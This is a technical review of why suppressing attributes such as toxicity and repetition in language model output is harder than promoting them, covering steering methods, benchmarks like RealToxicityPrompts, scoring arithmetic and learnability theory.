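# Keeping Language Models from Toxic and Repetitive Text: Why Suppressing an Attribute Is Harder Than Adding One

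## Attribute control and the two failures it tries to prevent

Attribute control means making a language model's text have or lack a chosen property, such as a positive tone, a topic or a level of civility. Researchers also call the field controllable or controlled text generation. Much of the work tries to prevent two properties, toxicity and repetition. Toxicity, in this literature, means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Repetition is a fault when a model repeats words, phrases or sentences for no purpose, sometimes endlessly. Both faults often persist after remedies that seem like they should work, such as training the model further on clean text or giving it a label for the kind of text wanted, which suggests that keeping a property out may be harder than putting one in.

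### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives the probability of a whole text:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The usual training method, maximum likelihood, adjusts the model's parameters to make the texts in a training collection as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing the sum of a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave each actual next token. Suppose a training page has "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is". A model that gave Canberra a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.11. If the page contains an insult copied from a forum, training makes the insult more probable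 in the same way. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) points out that standard training treats all of its data as positive examples. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) observes that this objective has no way to use texts marked as bad.

A trained language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, but there are different ways to generate text from those probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the trade-off with the capital of Australia. A well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but also gives some to Melbourne, Sydney and Perth, so sampling sometimes produces a wrong answer. Greedy decoding gets the capital right but tends to repeat itself in longer text.

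In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 a news item about English-speaking unicorns to continue. Beam search, which is similar to greedy decoding but tracks several high-probability candidates at once, ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university. Unrestricted sampling produced nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Their compromise, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, often 90 per cent.

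The decoding method matters when comparing toxicity and repetition. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) tested the same control method on both, but they used nucleus sampling for toxicity and greedy decoding for repetition, because repetition is most common under greedy decoding. A repetition score measured with greedy decoding is weak evidence of how much repetition users would see from a system that samples.

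### Control as a conditional probability

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) defines the task of control as generating a continuation (the text a model writes after a prompt) that flows naturally from the prompt and has the desired attribute but not an undesired one. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separates this from content control, which sets hard requirements, such as including a certain keyword. It also distinguishes explicit conditions, such as a request for a humorous tone, from implicit ones that hold even though nobody states them, such as the requirement that text not be toxic.

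An ordinary model supplies p(text), and control calls for p(text | attribute). Bayes' rule connects the two, and Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, built their method on it:

p(text | attribute) ∝ p(text) × p(attribute | text)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after multiplying, we rescale the results to make the probabilities add up to 1. The first factor keeps the text fluent. The second, which a classifier can estimate, favours texts that have the attribute.

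A model writes one token at a time, so the rule has to work at each token. Liu and colleagues use the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "her" a probability of 0.6 and "his" 0.4, and that 20 per cent of the continuations starting with "her" are harmless, against 90 per cent of those starting with "his". Multiplying each token's probability by its harmless share gives 0.12 for "her" and 0.36 for "his", and after rescaling "his" has a probability of 0.75.

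The 20 and the 90 are hard to obtain. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck explain in *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) that an exact figure requires a sum over every possible continuation of the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations. Methods that steer by this rule therefore approximate the second factor, and they differ largely in how they do it.

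Promoting an attribute means raising the share of texts that have it, and suppressing one means lowering that share, ideally to nothing. Dathathri and colleagues promoted several attributes in GPT-2's continuations of the words "The potato". The model produced an enthusiastic note about a potato chip recipe when steered towards positive sentiment, a warning that potatoes can kill you when steered towards negative sentiment, and a passage about nutrition research when steered towards science. Promotion can also be gradual. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), a notice for a campus event gains an exclamation mark as the enthusiasm setting rises. Successful suppression is not visible in this way, because a paragraph about potatoes without insults looks like most other paragraphs on the subject, so readers notice only the failures.

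On paper the two tasks are mirror images, because suppressing toxicity is the same as promoting its absence:

p(text | not toxic) ∝ p(text) × (1 − p(toxic | text))

Weng and colleagues take this route and define their attribute as non-toxicity. Toxic texts are rare, so they also change the classifier's training in a way the formula doesn't show, penalizing mistakes on toxic texts more heavily than the standard loss would.

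The same sentiment experiment can be described as promotion or suppression. Lu and colleagues, for example, describe steering towards positive text as "unlearning" negative sentiment. A more reliable difference between sentiment and toxicity may be that sentiment has two poles, each with its own vocabulary, whereas toxicity has one pole and a wide range of neutral text.

### Four places to intervene

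A developer can control a model's output by putting a label in front of every training text and then choosing a label at generation time. Keskar and colleagues built CTRL, a conditional model with 1.63 billion parameters, this way. After the words "A knife", the label Horror leads to a scene of screaming, and the label Reviews leads to a satisfied customer. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) judged CTRL less useful for controlling what not to generate, an early form of the claim that suppressing an attribute is harder than adding one.

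Clean-text training further trains an already trained model on text selected to lack the attribute. Its main version is domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), which *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) used to adapt models to fields such as biomedicine and news. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) applied DAPT to toxicity by further training GPT-2 on about 150,000 non-toxic web documents. In a recent variant, *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) trains on toxic text rewritten to remove the toxicity but keep the meaning.

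Decoding-time control changes the next-token probabilities during generation without changing the model's weights. Liu and colleagues run two extra models, an expert trained on civil comments and an anti-expert trained on toxic ones. They raise the probability of tokens that the expert rates higher than the anti-expert does and lower the rest. After "he grabbed", for example, "her" becomes less likely relative to "his".

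Training on negative examples shows the model text it should not write. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) adds a penalty of −log(1 − p) for an unwanted token, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The penalty is 0.11 when p is 0.1 and 2.3 when p is 0.9. If the model repeats a phrase it has just written, the tokens of the second copy are the negative examples.

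Some methods fit more than one of these categories. Lu and colleagues' Quark scores the model's own outputs, puts a label for the score in front of each, and trains the model on the labeled outputs. *CausalDetox* (2026) selects a small set of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and either adjusts them during generation or uses them to fine-tune the model.

### Why researchers study toxicity and repetition together

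Holtzman and colleagues used "degeneration" for output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. Gehman and colleagues extended the term to "toxic degeneration", in which a model produces toxic text, even from a harmless prompt. Their benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts, consists of sentence openings from the web. GPT-2 produced toxic text at least once in 25 continuations for 48 per cent of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

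Researchers trace both toxicity and repetition to likelihood training, though in different ways. Toxicity comes from the training data. Gehman and colleagues found a significant amount of offensive text in the web pages used to train GPT-2, and training the model to make those pages more probable also makes the insults in them more probable.

Repetition looks more like an exaggeration of something rare in the data. Welleck and colleagues found that 43 per cent of n-grams (runs of n tokens) were repeated within text from a model trained by maximum likelihood and decoded greedily, compared with 0.5 per cent in human writing. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next, so loops reinforce themselves.

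The cause of repetition is less settled than the cause of toxicity. Welleck and colleagues blame the likelihood objective itself, because repetition decreased when they changed it. That result shows that the new objective helps, but not that the old one caused the problem. Holtzman and colleagues blame decoding methods that search for the most probable text, while *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) attributes repetition to the training data.

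Researchers have also tested the same methods on both failures. Arora and colleagues tested Director, a model with a built-in classifier for unwanted tokens, on toxicity, contradiction and repetition. Lu and colleagues tested Quark on toxicity, sentiment and repetition. The two problems differ in how training examples can be labelled. To train Director's classifier, Arora and colleagues used existing datasets of labelled comments for toxicity, but labelled repetition with a program.

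Toxicity is a social judgement, and Gehman and colleagues note that annotators often disagree about it, partly because their own identity affects what they perceive as hateful. Automatic detectors also overrate the toxicity of sentences such as "I'm a gay man" and of text in African American English. Repetition is less subjective, since any two people who count the repeated word pairs in a paragraph will get the same number.

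Human writing contains repetition too, so a count of repeated tokens does not by itself show how much is too much. In the human text that Welleck and colleagues examined, 49 per cent of tokens had already occurred in the preceding 128 words, compared with 62 per cent of the model's predictions. The sensible target for repetition is therefore roughly the human rate, since eliminating repetition would damage the text, whereas developers generally want no toxicity.

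### What the evidence has to settle

Research on controlled text generation leans more towards adding attributes than suppressing them. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) reviewed 110 papers that presented new models or methods and found that sentiment, topic and keywords were the most common targets. When they re-tested 12 methods under identical conditions, most results were worse than originally reported. Comparing a sentiment score from one paper with a toxicity score from another is therefore unreliable.

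Even a single paper can measure different attributes on different scales. Liu and colleagues measure toxicity as the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic continuation out of 25, but sentiment as the average share of continuations that are positive. With the largest experts, their method produced 94.5 per cent positive continuations from neutral prompts, but it still produced at least one toxic continuation for 12.8 per cent of prompts.

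If sentiment were scored on the toxicity scale, a failure rate of 5.5 per cent per continuation would mean that up to 76 per cent of prompts showed at least one failure in 25, or fewer if the failures cluster on certain prompts. Sentiment could then look like the harder task. The comparison is rough, because unmodified GPT-2 wrote negative continuations half the time and toxicity starts from a different base, but it is enough to make the raw scores suspect.

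The results also call for care because most of these experiments use older models, GPT-2 or models like it, which had no safety training and are far weaker than the assistants people use now. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) still uses such pretrained models, including GPT-2 Large, because they produce toxic language more readily when provoked.

If suppressing an attribute is harder than promoting one, the cause may be that the model keeps what it learned from unwanted text through any later training. The training signal may also be responsible, because it consists of examples to imitate and has no standard way to mark an example as bad. Or the difference may come from the metrics, since one gloomy sentence barely changes an average, while one toxic sentence counts as a failure for the whole prompt.

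## How toxicity and repetition are measured

Most published toxicity figures come from RealToxicityPrompts and are usually based on a model's most toxic output in 25 attempts. Repetition scores count repeated sequences of words. These scoring choices partly determine how hard suppression appears to be.

### The prompts

Gehman and colleagues took their sentences from the OpenWebText Corpus, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data that consists of English web pages linked on Reddit. They scored the sentences with the Perspective API, a classifier made by Google's Jigsaw unit and due to shut down at the end of 2026. It gives each text a score from 0 to 1, which they read as the probability that the text is toxic.

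Because toxic sentences are rare on the web, Gehman and colleagues drew 25,000 sentences from each of four toxicity score bands (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1) rather than sampling at random. They cut each of the 100,000 sentences in half, kept the first half as the prompt and the second as the human continuation, and scored the halves separately. After some filtering, 21,744 prompts counted as toxic, with a score of at least 0.5, and 77,272 as non-toxic. The average prompt is about 12 tokens long.

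At least a third of the non-toxic prompts are openings of sentences that turned toxic in the second half, because half of the original sentences were toxic as a whole but only 22 per cent of the prompts are. A model that continues these openings in the style of the original web page will often produce toxic text, so scores on the non-toxic prompts probably overstate how often it would do so after an ordinary sentence.

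### From scores to results

In the standard test, a model generates 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. Perspective then scores each continuation without its prompt. Gehman and colleagues summarize the scores in two ways. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

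*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) adds a third measure, toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that count as toxic. It comes from HELM, a Stanford benchmark that ran dozens of models on the same tests. HELM used it as its main toxicity measure and drew only five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts.

Suppose a model writes four continuations for each of two prompts. The first set scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and the second scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Expected maximum toxicity is the average of 0.6 and 0.3, or 0.45. Toxicity probability is 0.5, because one of the two prompts produced a toxic continuation. Toxic fraction is 0.125, because one of the eight continuations is toxic.

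A maximum also depends on how well the classifier separates bad text from very bad text. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) examined completions of RealToxicityPrompts with Detoxify, another toxicity classifier, and found that a wide range of toxic passages received almost the same score, just below 1. Once a model's worst outputs score that high, we can't tell from the maximum whether they are getting worse.

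### What unmodified models scored

Gehman and colleagues tested five language model setups in 2020, none of which had the safety training that is now standard. Two of them used CTRL, one with its label for web text and the other with its label for Wikipedia.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
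|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, web label | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia label | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Model size made little difference. GPT-3 scored almost the same as the GPT-2 version in the test, although its 175 billion parameters were more than a thousand times as many. Gehman and colleagues point out that OpenAI designed GPT-3's training data to resemble GPT-2's. GPT-1, which was trained on books, scored highest, and Gehman and colleagues also found high levels of toxicity in those books.

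The models also produced toxic text without a prompt. Gehman and colleagues generated 10,000 passages from each model, given only a start-of-text marker, and estimated the expected maximum toxicity by repeatedly drawing random batches of these passages. It passed 0.5 within 100 passages for all five setups, and 0.9 within 1,000 for most.

With no prompt, CTRL with its Wikipedia label was clearly less toxic than the others. With a non-toxic prompt, its toxicity reached 0.44, close to GPT-2's 0.48, which shows that a dozen words of web text can largely cancel the label's effect. Gehman and colleagues found this surprising in a model "trained on just Wikipedia", but CTRL was trained on many collections, including OpenWebText, and the label only steers it toward Wikipedia's style. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a model trained only on Wikipedia would behave.

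### The arithmetic of the worst of 25

A toxicity probability of about 0.5 sounds as though half of what the model writes is toxic, but the true share is far smaller. Let p be the chance that a single continuation is toxic, and assume for illustration that p is the same for every prompt. The chance that all 25 continuations are clean is (1 − p)²⁵, so:

toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − p)²⁵

Liu and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 0.52 for unmodified GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts. This implies that about 2.9 per cent of continuations are toxic, or one in 35. Halving this rate would lower the toxicity probability only to 0.31. Lowering the probability to 0.01 would require a 72-fold reduction in the rate, to about 0.04 per cent, or one continuation in 2,500.

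Toxicity probability, the chance that at least one continuation of a prompt is toxic, depends on the number of continuations sampled as well as on the model. If 2.9 per cent of continuations are toxic, it is 0.14 with the five continuations HELM uses, 0.25 with ten and 0.52 with 25. Gehman and colleagues drew ten continuations per prompt from *Plug and Play Language Models*, a slow method, but 25 from the methods they compared it with, which lowers its toxicity probability relative to theirs.

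Real prompts differ in how often they lead to toxic text, so 2.9 per cent is a lower bound on the average rate. If 52 per cent of prompts produced toxic text a fifth of the time and the rest never did, the toxicity probability would again be 0.52, but more than 10 per cent of all continuations would be toxic. Halving the rate on every prompt would lower the score only to 0.48, because a prompt that produces toxic text one time in ten will almost always do so at least once in 25 continuations. A method can therefore remove much of a model's toxicity with little effect on its score.

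Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, provide a rough check. They had the small version of GPT-2 write one continuation per prompt, and 4.2 per cent of the continuations scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. Gehman and colleagues' result for the same model, 0.48, implies a rate of 2.6 per cent if every prompt is equally likely to produce a toxic continuation. The higher observed rate is consistent with some prompts being more likely to do so than others, although the two groups used different versions of Perspective and may have used different mixes of prompts.

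### Sentiment on the same scale

A sentiment score is an average over all the continuations, so halving the failures halves the distance to a perfect score. A method that fails on exactly one of 25 continuations for every prompt scores 96 per cent on the sentiment scale, but 1.0 on the toxicity scale, the worst possible result.

On a common scale, Liu and colleagues' results show a smaller gap between adding an attribute and suppressing one, though the gap doesn't quite disappear. Under the equal-rates assumption, their toxicity probability of 0.128 with the largest experts means about 0.55 per cent of continuations were toxic, roughly a fifth of the original rate. By comparison, steering neutral prompts towards positive sentiment cut negative continuations to a ninth of the original rate.

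Steering still worked better for sentiment than for toxicity, but Liu and colleagues also steered sentiment harder, setting their method's strength to 3.2 for sentiment and 2.0 for toxicity. Whether promoting an attribute was really easier than suppressing one depends on how much the extra strength reduced the quality of the text.

### Fluency and diversity

Researchers usually measure fluency by perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity is supposed to mean more fluent text.

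Liu and colleagues measured fluency by the perplexity of the continuations under a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Steering away from toxicity raised perplexity from 25.5 to 32.4 (27 per cent), while steering towards positive sentiment raised it from 29.3 to 45.8 (56 per cent). Steering towards positive sentiment removed a larger share of the failures but damaged fluency more, so these results don't show that it was easier for the same loss of fluency.

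Gehman and colleagues instead used perplexity to measure how well each detoxified model predicted human-written web text, and found little change from the original GPT-2. That test can detect general damage to a model, but it doesn't measure the quality of the text the model generates.

Even when two papers use the same model to measure perplexity, their figures may not be comparable. Lu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, as Liu and colleagues did, but they report a perplexity of 11.3 for unmodified GPT-2 Large, while Liu and colleagues report 25.5. Lu and colleagues copied the scores of older methods from Liu and colleagues' paper, so their table lists Quark at 12.5 and DExperts at 32.4. Relative to each paper's own baseline, Quark raised perplexity by 10 per cent and DExperts by 27 per cent, so Quark still does better, but the gap is much smaller than in the table.

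Perplexity can also miss repetition. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a model stuck on one phrase can get a very low perplexity. Researchers therefore also report diversity, most often as dist-n, the number of different n-grams divided by the length of the text. Liu and colleagues computed it over the 25 continuations of each prompt, so it also falls when the continuations are nearly identical.

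### Counting repetition

The standard measure of repetition within one text is rep-n, the percentage of n-grams that duplicate another in the same text:

rep-n = 100 × (1 − number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams)

Welleck and colleagues introduced rep-n as seq-rep-n, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each word counts as a token, the looping sentence "I don't know and I don't know and I don't know" has 11 tokens, which form 10 pairs. Only four pairs are different: "I don't", "don't know", "know and" and "and I". So rep-2 is 100 × (1 − 4/10), or 60 per cent. Four of the nine triples and four of the eight runs of four words are different, so rep-3 is about 56 per cent and rep-4 is 50 per cent.

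Lu and colleagues combine the three into one diversity score by multiplying the shares that are not repeats:

diversity = (1 − rep-2/100) × (1 − rep-3/100) × (1 − rep-4/100)

For the looping sentence this gives 0.40 × 0.44 × 0.50, or about 0.09. A text with no repeated pairs scores 1. Because the score is a product, heavy repetition at any one length lowers it sharply. For GPT-2 with ordinary training and greedy decoding, Lu and colleagues report 0.04, which is lower than the looping sentence's score.

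Length affects these measures because even a well-written long article reuses pairs such as "of the", so comparisons are fair only between texts of similar length. Unlike toxicity probability, rep-n is a proportion, so a model that repeats itself half as often gets half the score. Rep-n therefore reflects partial improvement, much as the sentiment score does.

Welleck and colleagues also measure repetition on human text, without having the model generate any. At each position, they check whether the model's most probable next token already occurred within a set number of preceding tokens. Some of these predictions are correct because people repeat words too, so a variant called wrep counts only the repeats that differ from the human writer's next token. Both versions use human-written text as context, so they can miss loops that build up when the model continues from its own output.

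### Comparing whole distributions

Dist-n and rep-n would both give a perfect score to a string of random words. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure that penalizes both nonsense and monotony. The paper distinguishes two errors. A model can write text that people would hardly ever write, such as a loop, or it can fail to produce the variety of text that people write.

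MAUVE starts with a sample of human texts and a sample of the model's texts. A language model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its content and style, and a clustering program groups similar vectors. Counting the texts from each sample in each group gives two histograms, P for the human texts and Q for the model's.

The usual way to compare two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(Q|P) is large when the model often writes things that are rare in human text, and KL(P|Q) is large when people often write things that the model rarely does. Either one becomes infinite if one side has texts in a group where the other has none. Pillutla and colleagues avoid this by comparing each histogram with a blend of the two:

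R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

The score is the area under the curve formed by plotting the two errors against each other as λ varies from 0 to 1, with each error rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the two distributions match and approaches 0 as they move apart. A single perplexity figure doesn't separate the two kinds of error.

MAUVE suits repetition well, because the sensible target is the human rate, but it suits toxicity less. Gehman and colleagues estimated that 2.1 per cent of the documents in OpenWebText are toxic, so a model that matched that collection perfectly would write toxic text at about the same rate. A successfully detoxified model ought to write toxic text less often than that.

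### Winning one measure by losing another

A model that answered every prompt with "Thank you" would have a toxicity probability of zero and could have low perplexity, so only its diversity scores would show that anything was wrong. Lu and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they trained Quark on only the least toxic fifth of its samples instead of all of them. Toxicity probability fell from 0.035 to 0.014, but diversity (dist-2) fell from 0.79 to 0.43 and perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9. They suspect the model overfitted to a narrow set of safe texts.

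Liu and colleagues saw a similar tradeoff when they removed the expert from DExperts and steered with the anti-expert alone. Toxicity probability fell from the original 0.52 to 0.191, but perplexity doubled to 52.0 and dist-3 fell from 0.85 to 0.73.

Two measures of toxicity can also rank models differently. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports both average toxicity, which is the mean of all the scores, and toxicity probability. In the languages with the most available text, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest average toxicity of the six multilingual models compared, at 0.197, but the lowest toxicity probability, at 0.264. This can happen when many completions get a middling score and few cross the 0.5 threshold. Which model counts as the most toxic then depends on whether frequent mild rudeness is considered worse than occasional insults.

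Completion length can also distort the comparison. The smallest model in that group, bloomz-560m, had the lowest average toxicity, but its completions averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Jain and colleagues suspect that it scored well because its completions were short and of poor quality.

### Later benchmarks

RealToxicityPrompts uses English prompts, caps continuations at 20 tokens and relies on a classifier that responds strongly to swear words. Most of its successors address one of these limitations.

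Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *ToxiGen* mainly to train and test classifiers on toxicity that contains no swear words. Existing classifiers tended to miss polite-sounding stereotypes and to flag harmless sentences such as "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong". The dataset contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, all written by GPT-3. About half are toxic, and 98.2 per cent of the statements contain no slurs or profanity.

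Jain and colleagues extended the original test to 17 languages, with 25,000 prompts in each. They used halves of documents instead of halves of sentences, so their prompts average about 400 tokens. Models could write up to 512 tokens in response. They preferred text that occurs naturally in each language because translation can change how toxic a sentence is. *Aya Model* (2024), which translated RealToxicityPrompts, found that the same prompts consistently scored as more toxic in some languages than in others. Half an English sentence may also carry different content from half of its Korean translation. Jain and colleagues still had to translate about 70,000 of their 425,000 prompts because one of their sources had filtered out pages with offensive words, leaving little toxic text in several languages.

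de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024), in *RTP-LX*, kept translation but gave it to professionals, who adapted about 1,000 of the original prompts into other languages and replaced American references where that made sense. In Haitian French, for example, George Washington became Toussaint Louverture. Native speakers added 50 to 100 prompts of their own per language that contain no profanity but could lead to something locally offensive. One Thai example asks about the role of a monarch. The result covers 28 languages, with human labels for eight kinds of harm. de Wynter and colleagues built it to test whether models can recognize toxicity, but *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) used its prompts to test what models write.

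Newer work also moves away from sentence completion, which is not how people use chatbots. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) tests models in Singapore's less-resourced languages by drawing them into toxic conversations, asking loaded questions and requesting toxic tweets. It reports the percentage of hateful responses for the conversations and tweets, and treats refusals as neutral, whereas completion tests have no clear way to handle them.

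*TriEval* (2026) scores text with a language model instead of Perspective, because an outside service can change between versions. A language model avoids that problem only if researchers keep using the same version.

Researchers still use the original prompts, but often only a selection of them, which makes results hard to compare. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) tests on about 1,200 "challenging" prompts. Gehman and colleagues originally selected this subset because the prompts led every unmodified model to produce text with a toxicity score of at least 0.9. They found that many of these prompts were themselves toxic and that the innocuous ones often ended in an open quotation or a phrase like "full of", although *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes the prompts as non-toxic. A model will score far worse on this subset than on a random sample of non-toxic prompts.

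The statistics used to summarize toxicity also vary. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports the share of outputs that are toxic, the average score of the 50 most toxic outputs, and the highest score in the test. Because the highest score depends on one output among thousands, it can stay high even when a method makes almost all the others less toxic.

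## What theory says about suppressing an attribute

Differences in scoring explain part of the gap between toxicity and sentiment, but several mathematical arguments suggest that suppressing an attribute would be harder than promoting one on any scoring scale. All of these arguments rest on assumptions that real models only partly meet, and some apply equally to promotion.

### Learning only from examples to imitate

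*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes ordinary training as imitation of internet text. The training objective has no term for text the model should avoid. A developer can delete toxic documents first, but the model then has to work out what to avoid from acceptable examples alone.

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that identifying a language from examples alone can be impossible. In his setting, a "language" is any set of permitted sentences, and the learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the true one. The learner sees permitted sentences one at a time, in any order, and every permitted sentence appears eventually. After each sentence, it names a candidate without being told whether it is right. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the true language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) recounts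 Gold's result that no learner can succeed on every candidate if the list contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

Suppose the sentences are numbered, and the rule is either "sentences 1 to n" for some n or "all sentences". We show the learner sentence 1 until it guesses "only 1", then add sentence 2 until it guesses "1 to 2", and so on. A learner that can recognize every finite rule must keep making these finite guesses, so it never settles on "all sentences", even if that is the true rule. If a learner instead guesses "all sentences" early and the true rule is finite, no permitted sentence can prove it wrong. Labelled negative examples solve both problems, because the learner can guess "all sentences" until a forbidden one appears, then set the limit just below the lowest forbidden number it has seen.

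Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved a similar result for detectors. They showed that determining whether a model ever produces incorrect statements is exactly as hard as Gold's problem for a program given only correct ones. A program given every possible statement, labeled correct or incorrect, can always succeed. The proof doesn't depend on what makes a statement unacceptable, so it would also apply to toxicity if toxicity had a sharp boundary.

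Gold's theorem fits language models only loosely, mainly because a model only has to write permitted sentences, not identify the rule that defines them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that this is possible for every countable list of infinite languages, even where identification is impossible. But their generator may keep to a small, safe part of the language. Karbasi and colleagues note that generating across the language's full range is harder, and in some cases as hard as identification. Lu and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice when they trained Quark on only its least toxic samples and it lost much of its diversity.

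Gold's setting also has no probabilities. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) presents this as a strength, since it separates what examples can reveal from statistical assumptions. But a language model's probabilities must add up to 1, so when imitation makes the training texts more probable, it also makes unseen text less probable to some extent.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, measured this indirect pressure by training small models on preferred answers to users' questions and tracking the probability of rejected answers, which were not used in training. That probability rose slightly at first, because the rejected answers resembled the preferred ones, and fell only later. Random strings of words became less probable from the start. Training on preferred answers therefore seems to make gibberish less likely sooner than fluent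 but unwanted answers.

In *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models*, Wick, Silverstein and colleagues (2020) found a related effect. Language models trained only on good English got better at predicting half-sensible sentences as the models grew larger and saw more data. The researchers generated these sentences with a crude model of three-word sequences, which copies real word sequences by design, so the result may overstate how far the effect extends to insults. But it shows that learning from good text can also improve predictions of bad text.

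Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) studied a problem closer to toxicity in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*. Their learner sees labelled examples from a true language and a harmful one, which may overlap, and must produce new sentences that belong to the first but not the second. They proved that this is at least as hard as Gold's identification problem. Ordinary generation is always possible in this framework, so avoiding harmful sentences is harder here than producing valid ones.

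They also proved that a learner can't, in general, identify the safe language even with harmful examples. Their proof uses integers as sentences. The true language contains all the integers, and the harmful one contains zero, the positive even numbers and an unknown stretch of negative numbers starting at −1. Each time the learner names the right safe set, an adversary labels the next negative number as harmful, which makes the answer wrong. Even with endless harmful examples, the learner can't tell where the stretch of negative numbers ends.

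Karbasi and colleagues' positive result requires a label for every possible statement, which no developer has. Anastasopoulos and colleagues' negative result assumes that an adversary chooses the examples and requires the learner to eventually stop making mistakes. The learner must also recognize when too little safe text remains and stop generating, which may account for some of the difficulty. A developer who would accept one toxic continuation in 10,000 faces an easier problem, but neither theorem establishes how much easier.

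### How little a "non-toxic" label reveals

Another argument concerns conditional models, which train with a label in front of each text. It follows from Bayes' rule alone. Suppose a share q of all texts is toxic and every text carries a correct label. After the label "non-toxic", a perfect model would give toxic texts a probability of zero and share out the freed probability among the rest:

p(text | non-toxic) = p(text) / (1 − q), for every non-toxic text

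If q is 2.9 per cent, the rate implied by GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, each clean text becomes only 3 per cent more probable. The probability of any group of texts changes by at most q.

This affects how much a model gains in training by paying attention to the label. A model that ignores it assigns a clean text p(text) instead of p(text) / (1 − q), so its penalty is higher by:

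−ln(1 − q)

The unit is the nat, as it was for the penalty of 0.69 for giving Canberra a probability of 0.5. At q = 2.9 per cent, ignoring the label adds 0.03 nats to the penalty for each continuation. The total penalty for a 20-token continuation at a perplexity of 25 is about 64 nats, so the label accounts for about one part in 2,000. For a sentiment found in half of all texts, ignoring the label adds 0.69 nats, more than 20 times as much.

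The label "toxic" is far more informative than "non-toxic". Ignoring it raises the loss on a toxic text by −ln(0.029), or 3.5 nats. Across the training collection, more than three quarters of the gain from learning the two labels comes from the few toxic texts. A model could achieve that part of the gain by learning to write insults after "toxic", while writing after "non-toxic" much as it would with no label. The labels therefore give a much stronger training signal for adding toxicity than for removing it.

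The weakness of the label "non-toxic" depends on the share of training texts that are toxic. If half were toxic, the label would carry 0.69 nats of information, the same as a sentiment label. But to raise the toxic share from 2.9 per cent to half, a developer would have to discard about 94 per cent of the collection or repeat each toxic text more than 30 times.

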